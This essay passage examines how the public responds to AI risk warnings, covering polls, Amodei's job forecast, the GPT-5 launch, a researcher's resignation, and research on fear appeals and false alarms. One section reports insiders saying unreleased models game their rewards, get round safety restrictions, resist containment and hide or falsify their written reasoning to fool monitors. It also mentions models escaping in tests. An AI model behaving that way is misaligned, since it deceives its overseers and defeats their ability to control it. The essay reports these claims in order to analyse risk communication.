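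The statement made news around the world. Days later, Rethink Priorities polled about 2,400 American adults on it, and nearly six in ten agreed. It was easy to agree with, since it didn't say how AI could cause extinction or what anyone should give up to prevent it. At a British summit that November, 28 countries signed a declaration acknowledging the possibility of catastrophic harm from AI. The statement may have contributed, as may GPT-4 and an earlier open letter calling for a six-month pause.

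### Amodei's forecast and the job figures

In May 2025, Amodei warned VandeHei and Allen of heavy losses in entry-level office jobs and unemployment of 10 to 20 percent within one to five years. He said companies building the technology had a duty to be honest about what was coming. Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, replied that he disagreed with almost everything Amodei said. Nvidia profits when people think AI is powerful, so commercial interest doesn't push every executive towards issuing warnings.

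American unemployment was about 4 percent at the time. A rise to 10 percent would put roughly 10 million more people out of work, and a rise to 20 percent about 27 million. No such rise has happened, but Amodei's forecast runs until May 2030, so it has not failed yet.

Studies from 2026 give mixed evidence on how AI has affected employment so far. In *No Widespread Displacement*, the Stanford economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19 percent below that of their peers. The Banque de France found that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, but found no clear fall in total employment. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring. Hartley and colleagues found no clear rise in layoffs in exposed American occupations.

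These results are compatible. An employer who expects AI to do routine work can stop recruiting graduates without dismissing anyone. That would hurt young applicants long before it showed up in layoffs or total employment, and it would be the beginning of what Amodei described.

The evidence that AI is the cause is weaker. An occupation is "exposed" if AI could do many of its tasks, whether or not employers use it for them. Interest rates rose sharply in 2022, and technology companies cut back after overhiring during the pandemic. Both would hurt young programmers, who are in one of the most exposed occupations. In Canada, youth hiring also fell in jobs with little exposure to AI, which suggests that part of the decline has other causes.

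People who dismissed the forecast in 2025 because their chatbots made silly mistakes have not been proved right or wrong. The best reason for doubt so far is that employers reorganise work slowly, and the best reason for concern is the gap among young workers. People could not have learned about either from a chatbot.

### The launch that seemed to prove a stall

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, introduced GPT-5 in August 2025 by comparing it to an expert with a doctorate. The launch went badly. GPT-5's router, the software that sends each question to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, broke down on the first day, and Altman admitted that this made GPT-5 seem much dumber. OpenAI also withdrew GPT-4o, an older model that many users were fond of, and brought it back for subscribers after complaints.

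After one poor launch, commentators declared that AI progress had stalled. David Sacks, who advised President Trump on AI, took the launch as evidence that predictions of rapid, dangerous progress had been wrong. People who worry about AI feared that the launch had undone years of work to persuade officials to take much stronger systems seriously.

METR put GPT-5's time horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, compared with about an hour and a half for o3, which OpenAI had released in April. That pace, a doubling roughly every six months, was close to the long-run trend and did not indicate a stall. According to Altman, the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day also rose from under 1 percent to 7 percent, which gave many casual users their first contact with a stronger kind of model. GPT-5 still gained a reputation as a failure, probably because people compared it with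 what OpenAI had promised.

Louis Rosenberg, a computer scientist, wrote in a guest essay for VentureBeat in late 2025 that public sentiment turned sharply negative after the launch of GPT-5, mostly because casual users judged the model by its surface flaws instead of its underlying capabilities. In his view, people then accepted talk of a bubble because they were in denial, the first stage of grief, about losing their place as the most intelligent beings on Earth.

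Rosenberg cites no poll to show that opinion changed, and his diagnosis is hard to test because a person who calmly disagrees with him looks the same as a person in denial. "Negative" sentiment can also mean either disappointment with AI or fear of it, which have opposite implications for warnings. In October 2025, two months after GPT-5's launch, a YouGov survey for Yahoo News asked 1,770 American adults about the future of AI. According to *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026), an unsigned post on the blog SmarterArticles, 63 percent thought AI was at least somewhat likely to become too advanced for humans to control. In the same survey, 85 percent of chatbot users found chatbots at least somewhat helpful. Whatever commentators concluded from GPT-5, most of the public apparently didn't expect AI to stay harmless.

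### "Something Big Is Happening"

Matt Shumer, who runs a small AI company, centred his warning on the popular explanation. His February 2026 essay, *Something Big Is Happening*, compared the moment to February 2020, when Covid was spreading but most people had not noticed. He described AI doing his technical work from start to finish, predicted that other office workers would have the same experience within one to five years, and told readers not to judge AI by free or old versions.

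The essay went viral, and people who replied accepted more of it than the titles of their replies suggest. In *Fact checking AI claims*, Weeks, who works in AI communications at the insurer Manulife, agreed that progress was fast and that most people were judging AI by outdated experiences. But Weeks rejected the comparison with Covid, because the virus forced every country to respond within weeks, whereas organisations adopt software slowly. Morgan Stanley, for example, took about two years to bring an AI assistant from first trials to thousands of its financial advisers. In a 2026 survey by the accounting firm PwC, 56 percent of companies investing in AI saw no return.

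Ten months later, Shumer and Weeks each look right about a different part of the argument. By December 2020, Covid had closed schools and borders and killed more than 1.5 million people. AI has not disrupted daily life on that scale since Shumer wrote, as Weeks expected. But Weeks also argued that AI progress was running into physical limits, and cited METR's estimate that the time horizon doubled about every seven months. METR's November estimate of the doubling time is about half as long. The gap between what AI can do and what employers do with it has therefore widened.

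Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI*, objected mainly to the tone of Shumer's warning. They work for the Abundance Institute, which favours light regulation of new technologies. They argued that a comparison with a pandemic that killed millions was certain to frighten people, whatever Shumer intended, and that frightened voters push legislators to restrict a useful tool. Shumer later said he had not meant to scare anyone.

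They also saw a contradiction between Shumer's complaint that a remarkably small number of people are shaping the future and his description of building whole apps from a few sentences that anybody could write. Both can be true. A florist who builds an ordering app with AI has gained a useful power, but she has no say in which model a laboratory trains next or what precautions it takes. Her new power is relevant to the economic warnings, since she might start a business with it, but it doesn't help her if a laboratory loses control of a system.

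In his essay, Shumer first told readers that they underestimated AI and then warned them, which is roughly the sequence the missing experiment would follow in a survey. Nobody seems to have questioned the same readers before and after they read it. Shumer also combined the correction with a frightening analogy and practical advice, so even a clear change in opinion would have been hard to attribute to the correction.

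### A resignation reaches Congress

Jacob Coxon announced his resignation from Anthropic on X on September 8, 2026. He was 27 and had spent three years on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, at OpenAI and then for four months at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly and that the people building AI believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. VandeHei and Allen put the announcement's views at 142 million within two days.

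Coxon was junior and the warning was not new, so the response needs explaining. *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (The News International, 2026) points out that Congress had ignored similar warnings from Hinton and from the former OpenAI researchers Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever. It attributes the difference to Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team. Hubinger backed Coxon within hours and, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026), also said Anthropic had no plan yet. It is harder for a company to dismiss the current employee in charge of the problem as disgruntled than to dismiss a former employee that way.

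Timing may have mattered as much. When Coxon claimed that companies might lose control of their systems, OpenAI and Anthropic had just disclosed, about a week apart, that they had lost control of models in tests. Washington was already nervous about the OpenAI model's escape that summer.

Solender (2026), in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*, reported that dozens of members of Congress called for action within three days. Most were Democrats, but the Republican senator Ted Cruz, who usually argues strongly for beating China in AI, called the risks "dangerous and frightening". Members proposed a special session, a select committee, a compulsory kill switch and a pause in advanced AI development.

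Party leaders showed little urgency. The House had only four working days left before the November elections, and its Republican speaker planned to use some of them for a narrow bill about data centers. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to tackle in 2027 if they won a majority. One senior Democrat told Solender anonymously that Coxon was wrong and that people who make such extreme predictions usually damage their own credibility.

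Some of the bills that followed were already in progress when Coxon resigned. Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran had introduced their kill switch bill after the OpenAI incident, and Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar had announced their ban on superintelligence on September 3, five days before the resignation. The News International reports that Cruz joined Amy Klobuchar and John Thune in sponsoring a bill that would let regulators demand safety tests and block dangerous models. It credits the resignation for this bill, but the report appeared only four days after Coxon resigned, and senators rarely agree on a bill of that scope so quickly. Coxon more plausibly drew attention and support to plans politicians had already made.

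On September 12 Amodei also responded, calling for a slower pace of development, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea. President Trump said he had no concerns about extinction and worried more about losing the AI race. He later called the fears a hoax.

SmarterArticles argues that public belief in the danger rose while behaviour stayed the same, but its evidence for both claims is poor. To show the rise in belief, the post compares Politico's September poll with YouGov's October 2025 survey, but the two pollsters asked different questions. To show the lack of action, it cites a London protest from February 2026 and a Gallup list of national worries from March. Neither can show how people responded to something that happened months later, in September. Gallup also asked only about 16 worries it had chosen in advance, and AI was not one of them.

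In the Politico poll, taken just after the warning, 48 percent said AI was already good enough and companies should pause development, while 31 percent wanted them to carry on. Landymore reports that 58 percent of Kamala Harris voters favoured a pause, compared with 44 percent of Trump voters. The two groups differed less on whether AI might destroy humanity, so some people who share that fear evidently distrust a pause as the remedy.

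### Are the warnings marketing?

Critics have long suspected that AI companies warn that their products could end the world in order to make them seem extraordinarily powerful. Politico's poll found that 26 percent of Americans considered the warnings a marketing stunt, while about half thought AI leaders believed them.

In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, published in the British magazine Prospect in October 2026, the science writer Philip Ball argues that the AI industry has spent years cultivating a myth of geniuses who create technologies beyond ordinary understanding. He says journalists who accept the myth assume that the people who build AI must know best whether it will kill everyone, and don't ask where their predictions come from. Ball thinks the industry now believes the myth too. On this account, Coxon can be completely sincere and still be repeating a story that serves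 his former employers.

Ball is right that building a system doesn't make someone an authority on everything it might do to the world. A researcher in pretraining has good evidence about how fast models improve but knows much less about how governments would react to a dangerous one, and a forecast of extinction depends on both. But this is a reason to ask for the researcher's arguments, and Ball can't refute those with a history of the industry's self-image.

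In 2021, the historian of technology Lee Vinsel named a related habit among critics of technology "criti-hype". He argued that they accept a company's inflated claims about its product but present the technology as terrifying instead of miraculous. In his view, both versions exaggerate what the technology can do and distract people from its duller, real problems. His examples included forecasts that robots would cause mass unemployment.

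His criticism works only when the claims about capability are false. Some were false in 2021, when companies were promising self-driving cars for everyone. The criticism is less convincing about AI's mathematical or programming ability in 2026, which outsiders can test. It may still apply to forecasts of mass unemployment that are based on AI's abilities and leave out how employers will behave.

Critics have also accused AI companies of regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes the rules meant to restrain it. Large AI companies can afford compliance departments that start-ups can't, so strict rules could protect them from competitors. In October 2025, Sacks accused Anthropic of using fear to pursue this strategy. But a company can want safety rules because it is afraid and still prefer a version that suits it. Regulatory capture explains the details of a company's proposals better than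 it explains why the company is worried.

The strongest reply to the claim that AI warnings are marketing is that many of the people who give them have no AI product to sell. Hinton left Google in 2023 so he could speak freely, and told the BBC in September 2026 that Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 percent was "not unreasonable". Bengio and Stuart Russell, a professor at Berkeley, have warned about AI for years while working at universities. The philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in 2014, before OpenAI existed.

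Coxon gave up money to speak out. According to Kanchwala, in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*, he resigned two months before his stock options would have vested, and Anthropic went public about ten weeks after he resigned. Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026) reports that he denied his posts were a marketing stunt. They would have been strange marketing, since he accused the company of gambling with people's lives just before it asked investors for money.

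Leaving a company doesn't make someone neutral, however. Pirate Wires' *Former Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon became a media superstar* (2026) claims, citing unnamed sources, that a public relations firm with several AI safety advocates as clients booked Coxon's interviews, though he had said he wasn't working with outside groups. The evidence for this is thin. If the claim were true, it would suggest that advocates had amplified his message, which is different from Anthropic marketing its products, and it wouldn't show whether he believed what he wrote.

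Academics disagree with each other too. Sandra Wachter of the Oxford Internet Institute, who also has no commercial interest in chatbots, told the Guardian that Terminator scenarios distract from real issues. People like Hinton and Russell are independent of the companies, so the fear did not come only from company publicity, but it may still be wrong.

Each explanation predicts different evidence:

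| Explanation for a company's warning | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| Marketing | Internal plans to use warnings as publicity; customers who prefer a supplier after reading its warnings |
| A bid for favourable rules | Support only for rules that burden smaller rivals or replace stricter laws |
| Sincere but mistaken fear | Private worry that matches the public warnings, and predictions that repeatedly fail |
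| Sincere and well-founded fear | Private worry, expensive precautions, and dangerous behaviour that outsiders can confirm |

In February 2015, before he co-founded OpenAI and when he had no AI product to advertise, Altman wrote on his blog that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. That May, in a private email to Musk later released in a lawsuit, he wrote that almost certainly nobody could stop humanity from developing AI, and suggested that somebody other than Google should get there first. The email is evidence that his worry was sincere, and it also shows how easily such worry can become a reason to compete to build AI.

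Anthropic endorsed California's law on catastrophic AI risks in 2025. The law's heaviest duties apply only to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, so they fall on Anthropic but not on start-ups. This counts against the simplest version of the regulatory capture charge, which is that large AI companies warn about risks to get rules that hold back smaller competitors. But the law's requirements are mild, and a company might support a mild law to avoid a harsher one.

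Researchers could test the marketing explanation more directly by showing corporate software buyers the same AI product with or without a warning from its maker, and measuring whether the warning makes them more willing to buy. If it makes them less willing, executives who warn of catastrophe to sell AI are using a technique that deters these buyers.

### Warnings about models nobody outside can see

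In November 2026 the warnings became even harder for the public to check. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, cited more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the companies. They said both companies had models that were far more powerful than the ones on sale and difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests. Some insiders thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models.

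The sources described two technical problems. The first comes from reinforcement learning, in which a more capable model finds more ways to get a high score without doing what its makers wanted, including ways around safety restrictions. The second is that researchers have relied on monitoring models by reading the reasoning they write down before answering, but the strongest internal models increasingly omit their reasoning or write a misleading version to satisfy the people who check it.

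Someone using a chatbot would not see either problem. A model that hides its reasoning from trained monitors will not reveal it in an ordinary exchange, such as a request for a recipe.

Outsiders can check some claims about what unreleased models can do. An Anthropic mathematician used one to produce a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a question about prime numbers that had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can verify a proof without access to the model. Evidence that a model resists control is harder to inspect because most of it stays in the company's records. Outsiders learn about it only when the company publishes a test, an employee talks or a model escapes.

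Mills' sources were unnamed, and two dozen people can't speak for companies that employ thousands. Frightened people are also more likely to contact a reporter than their contented colleagues. But the companies did not reject the concerns. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that it had delayed a recent model's training to improve security.

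Withholding the strongest models might be sensible, but it would make the warnings harder to believe. People would see chatbots improve slowly or not at all, and could conclude, as many did after GPT-5, that progress had stalled. Meanwhile, insiders would be describing systems that grew more alarming every month. Sceptics could not tell whether a company was holding back a dangerous model or had nothing new to release.

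Outside inspectors could narrow this gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, already tests some models before release. If it also examined models that companies don't intend to release, and published its findings, the public could rely on a source that isn't selling a product or defending a decision to resign. Companies would have good reason to keep some details secret, since a precise account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals. But an inspector could still say whether an employee's description of a model was accurate.

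### Reach, belief and the warnings nobody remembers

X counts a view whenever a post appears on a logged-in user's screen, including when the same person sees it twice, so the 142 million views of Coxon's warning do not show how many people read or believed it. Many of those who saw it live outside the United States. Shumer's audience is no easier to interpret. One of Weeks' readers asked what "viral" means now and whether bots had inflated the figures.

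To see whether a warning changed opinion, pollsters need to ask the same question shortly before and shortly after it. Our World in Data notes that comparable long-run data on attitudes to AI are rare and that most surveys cover a single point in time. For the five cases, the closest repeated measurements are months or years apart.

| Event | Closest repeated question | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
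| Extinction statement, May 2023 | Names AI as a possible cause of extinction | 12% (April 2023) | 15% (April 2024) |
| Amodei's forecast, May 2025 | Expects AI to lead to fewer jobs | 64% (2024) | 71% (June 2026) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | Names AI as a possible cause of extinction | 15% (April 2024) | 24% (December 2025) |
| Shumer's essay, February 2026 | More concerned than excited about AI | 50% (June 2025) | 52% (June 2026) |
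| Coxon's resignation, September 2026 | No close match | – | – |

The first rise is small enough to be chance, since each of those surveys covered only about 300 people. The rise across the launch of GPT-5 is too large to be chance, and one would expect a fall if the launch had persuaded the public that AI was harmless. But the two surveys were 20 months apart, and the launch might have slowed a rise that would otherwise have been larger. Amodei's warnings, graduates' trouble finding work, or employers blaming AI for layoffs could explain why more people expect fewer jobs.

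The five cases are also a biased sample, because people remember them for the attention they attracted. Researchers have resigned from AI laboratories over safety before, and many essays have compared AI to an approaching disaster. Most of these warnings reached few people. Looking only at the successes can make a resignation or a striking analogy seem like the reason a warning spread, even when hundreds of forgotten warnings had the same features.

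A fairer study would collect all the warnings from a group such as employees who left a frontier laboratory between 2023 and 2026, and compare the ones that spread with the ones that didn't. It could test whether Coxon's warning spread because a current colleague supported him, as The News International suggests, or simply because he was the first to resign after two well-publicised escapes. A pollster could also cheaply ask a random sample of people the same two questions every week, one about jobs and one about human survival, so that there would be data from before and after the next famous warning.

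## What research on warnings about other hazards suggests

Researchers have tested warnings about disease, climate change and tornadoes for much longer than warnings about AI, and some studies used records of who acted or who died. How far their results apply to AI depends on how alike the situations are. A smoker can stop smoking, but a member of the public can't stop a laboratory from training a model. A forecaster who warns of a tornado learns within the hour whether it came, whereas nobody has a record of past AI catastrophes to check forecasts against.

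### Fear without a remedy

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model, an influential account of how people respond to frightening messages. It has four steps:

1. A person judges the threat by how severe it is and how likely it is to affect her. If it seems minor or remote, she ignores the message.
2. If the threat seems serious, she becomes afraid and judges efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response would work and whether she could carry it out.
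3. If efficacy seems high, she deals with the danger, for example by booking a cancer test.
4. If efficacy seems low, she deals with her fear instead.

The fourth step can take several forms. *Vaccine Perceptions Outweigh Emotional Flow in Predicting HPV Vaccination Intentions* lists avoiding the subject, playing it down, rejecting the message and becoming defensive.

A warning of AI catastrophe describes an extremely severe threat to everyone but usually offers ordinary listeners little they can do about it. Witte's model therefore predicts that many listeners will change the subject or call the warning hype. They look just like people who think chatbots are too trivial to be dangerous. But seeing what AI can do might lead someone who underrates it to take the warning more seriously, while only making someone who is already frightened keener to avoid the subject.

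Polls only partly fit this prediction. People who control their fear through denial should tell pollsters that they aren't worried, yet most respondents say they are. Avoidance fits the polls better, since people who avoid thinking about AI would rarely name it as a top problem, but people who are more worried about their rent would also rarely name it.

### What frightening messages achieve

*Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum, Hepler and colleagues, 2015) combined 127 articles covering 248 separate samples and 27,372 people. On average, frightening messages moved people's attitudes, intentions and behaviour towards the recommendation by 0.29 standard deviations. If these outcomes follow a bell curve, about 61 percent of people who got the frightening message were closer to the recommendation than the average person in the comparison group.

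Some kinds of message worked better than others. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Comparison | Larger effect | Smaller effect |
|---|---|---|
| With or without a statement that the response works or is manageable | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Recommends a one-off action or a repeated one | 0.43 | 0.21 |
| Stresses both severity and personal risk, or neither | 0.39 | 0.12 |

Frightening messages that did not mention efficacy still worked, but about half as well as those that did. Tannenbaum and colleagues found no conditions under which frightening messages backfired on average. This contradicts the strong form of Witte's prediction, that fear without a remedy drives people away from the recommendation. The evidence supports the weaker form well, that including a remedy makes the message more effective.

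Results varied widely between studies, and some small experiments found that frightening messages backfired. In a 1990 experiment, a frightening message had an effect of −0.55 when it gave people little reason to think they could protect themselves, and +0.64 when it gave them good reason. Each figure is based on only 42 people.

Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), in *Threatening communication*, used much stricter criteria and included only six experiments, all of which varied threat and efficacy independently and measured behaviour. In these, raising the threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. Six studies are few, but Tannenbaum and colleagues' average also includes attitudes and intentions, which are easier to change than behaviour. A review of 54 articles on vaccination, *Message Effectiveness of Fear Appeals in Vaccination Communication Campaigns*, found only one that measured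 behaviour, and in that study the frightening message made no difference to how many people got a tetanus vaccine.

Public bodies also disagree about frightening messages. According to *Fear appeals to promote better health behaviors*, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention favours them, while the Drug Free Action Alliance considers them ineffective.

Tannenbaum and colleagues also found that very frightening messages worked no better than moderately frightening ones in the 21 samples that allowed a comparison. A campaigner who has already said that AI could kill a great many people may therefore gain nothing from a more gruesome description. The researchers tested three predictions from terror management theory about messages that mention death, and none held. This is another reason to doubt that people reject extinction warnings because the warnings remind them of death.

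The same data include a 1974 study by Smart and Fejer, in which frightening messages about marijuana had almost no effect on users or non-users. A message about a fictional drug had an effect of 1.66, more than five times the overall average. Presumably people already had opinions about marijuana but not about the invented drug. If AI works the same way, people may resist a warning about "AI", which they think they know, more than a warning about a kind of system they have never used. But this is a single study, and it also shows that people can learn to fear something that doesn't exist.

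Most of this research concerns health. Only 13 of the 248 samples dealt with the environment or society, and their average effect was similar, at 0.24. The remedy for a health risk is usually something one person can do and benefit from alone. A petition against dangerous AI protects the person who signs it only if many others sign, legislators respond and the law works. A campaigner can honestly tell Ruth that she is able to sign, but can't promise that signing will help. Economic warnings are more like health warnings, because a bookkeeper who learns a new skill or builds savings benefits even if nobody else does the same.

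### Telling people that experts agree

Almost all climate scientists agree that human activity is changing the climate, but the public often underestimates this consensus. Campaigners have tried telling people what percentage of scientists agree. *A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* (2024) measured the effect on 10,527 people. One group read that 97 percent of climate scientists agree that human-caused climate change is happening. A second group also read that 88 percent agree it is a crisis, and a third read a control message.

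| Outcome | Effect of the 97 percent message, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| Estimate of how many scientists agree | 0.47 |
| Belief in climate change and its human cause | 0.06 to 0.10 |
| Worry about climate change | 0.05 |
| Support for public action | no direct effect |

Adding the 88 percent figure made no further difference, possibly because participants had underestimated it by only 4 percentage points, versus 12 for the 97 percent figure. Two earlier meta-analyses, mostly of American studies, also found a large effect on the estimate and small effects on beliefs and worry. The 27-country samples were not representative, since 68 percent of participants had a university degree. But the messages worked better on people who distrusted climate scientists or leaned right, so warnings may still influence distrustful audiences.

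These experiments come closer than most AI studies to testing the logic of the popular explanation. The researchers corrected a factual mistake and then measured how much more worried people became. Worry rose only about a tenth as much as people's estimates of how much scientists agree. A campaign that taught the public what frontier models can do might likewise change what people believe about AI without worrying them much more. The comparison is loose, because learning that scientists agree is different from seeing what a technology can do.

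Consensus messages are harder to write about AI because experts don't agree on how dangerous it is. In the AI Impacts survey, the median researcher put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 5 percent. A campaigner could truthfully say that half of the researchers put it at 5 percent or more, and a critic could truthfully say that half put it at 5 percent or less. Much of the message's persuasive effect would therefore depend on its wording, whereas the climate message corrects a mistake with a single number.

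An honest message about expert opinion could even reduce concern. American AI experts were much more optimistic than the public when Pew surveyed both groups, and hearing that might reassure many people. Reporting the full range of expert estimates would inform people, but the climate experiments don't show how they would respond. Communicators could also look for narrower questions on which experts might agree, such as whether developers can reliably tell when a model is hiding its reasoning, but someone would first have to survey the experts.

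### When the predicted disaster doesn't come

People may stop listening to warnings that don't come true. Psychologists call this the cry wolf effect, and Shlomo Breznitz made it a subject of research in the 1980s. Tornado warnings are a good test case because about three in four in the United States are false alarms.

*False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (Simmons and Sutter, 2009) compared deaths and injuries from tornadoes between 1986 and 2004. Tornadoes killed and injured more people where a larger share of warnings had been false, even after the researchers allowed for other differences. An increase of one standard deviation in the share of false alarms raised expected deaths by 12 to 29 percent. Earlier warnings reduced deaths by a similar amount. If forecasters had issued more warnings to catch more tornadoes, the extra false alarms would have roughly cancelled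 the benefit.

For *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) surveyed about 4,000 people in the southeastern United States and found that the share of false alarms in a person's county did not predict whether they took shelter or other protective action. People didn't know the true share and thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. Surprisingly, those who thought false alarms were common were more likely to act.

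The two results may differ because Simmons and Sutter counted casualties while Lim and colleagues relied on what survivors said they had done. The survey was also less likely to find an effect because the average participant lived in a county where nearly nine in ten warnings were false, and differences between counties were small. Other studies that Lim and colleagues review had equally mixed results. One of them found that people also lose trust when forecasters miss a tornado, so forecasters can't protect their reputations just by withholding warnings.

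A laboratory experiment suggests a better way to limit the damage. In LeClerc and Joslyn's (2015) *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, students ran an imaginary road maintenance company for 60 winter nights. Salting the roads cost $1,000, and leaving them unsalted on a freezing night cost $5,000, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was at least 20 percent. A computer advised the students when to salt, and the researchers varied how cautious its advice was.

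When the computer recommended salting at a 20 percent chance of freezing, 64 percent of its recommendations were false alarms. Raising the threshold to 30 percent reduced that share only to 60 percent and did not significantly improve students' decisions or their trust. When students saw the probability of freezing alongside the advice, they followed good advice more often, and the average expected cost of their decisions fell from about $1,050 a night to $991.

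Probabilities did not always help. In an earlier version of the task, students who saw them salted less often than other students when the chance of freezing was between 17 and 23 percent, even though salting was still worthwhile. They seem to have treated an unlikely event as one they could ignore. Warning people that AI has a 5 or 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe might likewise make them less cautious than they should be, even if the number is accurate.

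### What a 10 percent warning means

A forecaster is well calibrated if the events she gives a 10 percent chance happen about 10 percent of the time. Suppose a panel of inspectors announces every January that there is a 10 percent chance of an AI system shutting down a hospital network that year, and the panel is exactly right about the odds. Each year has a 90 percent chance of ending without a shutdown, and there is a 35 percent chance that ten years pass without one (0.9 to the tenth power).

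The hospitals should still listen to the warnings. If a backup system costs $1 million a year and would prevent $20 million in damage from an event with a 10% chance of happening each year, the expected loss without it is $2 million a year. Buying the system is sensible, although it will look like a waste of money in most years.

A quiet year should hardly change anyone's opinion of the panel. Suppose a hospital manager thinks the panel, which puts the annual risk at 10 percent, is as likely to be right as a critic who puts it at 1 percent. The chance of a quiet year is 90 percent if the panel is right and 99 percent if the critic is. Her confidence in the panel should therefore fall only from 50 to 48 percent after one quiet year, and to 28 percent after ten. If the panel had put the risk at 90 percent, a single quiet year should cut her confidence from 50 to 9 percent.

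Forecasters who exaggerate a risk to get attention lose credibility much faster when nothing happens. If Hubinger is right that the chance of AI killing humanity within a decade is a little over 10 percent, by far the most likely outcome is that humanity will survive to 2036 and critics will say he was wrong. But one decade without a catastrophe would not disprove his estimate.

Warnings that give a date but no probability cause a different problem. Amodei said only that AI *could* cause mass unemployment by May 2030. If unemployment is 6 percent by then, critics will call this a false alarm, and his supporters can reply that he never said it was likely. If he had given a 30 percent chance, that one outcome still wouldn't show whether his estimate was right, but people could check whether roughly three in ten of his 30 percent forecasts came true.

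Forecasters who warn of extinction can build this kind of track record only on earlier events that they argue should come first, such as a model copying itself to outside computers or an AI system running most of a laboratory's research. They can't build one on extinction itself, because everyone alive has only ever seen such warnings fail. The extinction warning deserves more attention if the earlier events keep happening when predicted, and less if they don't.

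### A film that made nuclear war vivid

On November 20, 1983, about 100 million Americans watched *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas and Missouri. It was perhaps the largest attempt ever to show the public a catastrophe that hadn't happened. Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film as having moved public opinion, but surveys from the time show a more complicated effect.

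Opponents of nuclear weapons expected the film to win people to their cause, while conservatives feared it would cause panic. Overpeck (2012) recounts in *‘Remember! It's Only a Movie!’* that psychologists and doctors prepared for a flood of distressed viewers, but the telephone hotlines stayed mostly quiet. The next day, many students at a Catholic high school in Maryland seemed too numb to discuss the film, but a student elsewhere later said that he and his friends considered it a flop.

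Adams and colleagues (1984), in *Before and After "The Day After"*, interviewed 510 people by telephone before the film was broadcast that evening and 418 afterwards. Support for a freeze on nuclear weapons did not change, and neither did opinions on how likely or terrible a nuclear war would be. The one clear change was a rise from 47 to 58 percent in the share of people who wouldn't say whether President Reagan or his rival Walter Mondale was more likely to preside over a nuclear war. This slightly favoured Reagan, whose nuclear policy the film's supporters mostly opposed.

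Schofield and Pavelchak (1989), in *Fallout From The Day After*, asked different questions and did find changes. They surveyed households two weeks before the film and again afterwards. Nuclear war was more on people's minds after the film, and they were more likely to say they would take part in activities against it, especially if they had watched the film. But people also felt less able to influence events, thought they were less likely to survive a nuclear war, and had less desire to survive one.

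The two surveys don't necessarily conflict. By 1982, as many as eight in ten Americans already supported a freeze, so the film had few people left to convince, but it could still make people think about the subject more. Polls about AI show a similar difference between concern and salience, so a vivid film about AI might raise salience more than concern.

Some of these changes may not have come from the film. Many also appeared in people who hadn't watched it, which Schofield and Pavelchak attributed to the publicity. But the Soviet Union walked out of missile talks in Geneva three days after the broadcast, which could also have made people think more about nuclear war. A dissertation, *Psychological responses to the threat of nuclear war*, found no effect from watching the film. People who felt they had more control over political events were more likely to watch it.

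The results are hard to reconcile with Witte's model. The film showed a terrible threat and no remedy, and people's sense of efficacy fell, yet more of them intended to act. Steyaert and colleagues (1985), in *When Imagination Defies Television*, had predicted that the film would reduce students' intention to prevent nuclear war because it showed a threat without a remedy. Their main finding was instead that viewers became more negative about nuclear weapons, while students who hadn't watched became more favourable towards nuclear warfare. They surveyed only 63 students before and after, so this odd result could easily be chance.

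The film may have mattered most through its effect on Reagan, who saw it at Camp David a month before it aired and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed." Craig (2023), in *The Day After*, an article named after the film, argues that it helped turn him towards a less confrontational policy. Overpeck sees no immediate effect on policy, since Reagan went ahead with new missiles in Europe and wanted faster work on missile defence. The film's influence on him can't be tested by experiment, so the question will probably stay open.

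In late 1981, three-quarters of Americans expected a nuclear war within a few years, and everyone knew that the weapons existed and worked. AI campaigners, by contrast, would have to persuade people that the threat is possible at all. Real incidents such as the OpenAI model's escape may do that better than a film about an AI takeover.

### Which practices have the best support

Informing people and persuading them are different aims, and researchers measure them differently. LeClerc and Joslyn checked whether students made better decisions, while Tannenbaum and colleagues checked whether people moved towards the recommendation, regardless of whether it was a good one. Smart and Fejer's message was very persuasive but gave people no real information, because the drug it described was fictional.

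The table rates the evidence for using four practices in warnings about AI. None is rated "strong", which would require consistent results from many experiments on AI itself.

| Practice | Evidence that it informs | Evidence that it persuades |
|---|---|---|
| State probabilities and dates | Moderate | Weak, and low numbers may reduce action |
| Pair the threat with a feasible response | Weak | Moderate for jobs, weak for catastrophe |
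| Use independent messengers | Weak | Weak |
| Show relevant capability | Moderate | Mixed |

Stating probabilities and dates is the best-supported way to help people judge a warning, though the evidence comes from studies of students and icy roads. People may ignore a low probability, so a speaker can present it alongside the cost of acting. For instance, she might say that she sees a 10 percent chance of a serious accident within five years, and that the inspections she wants would cost a small fraction of the likely damage.

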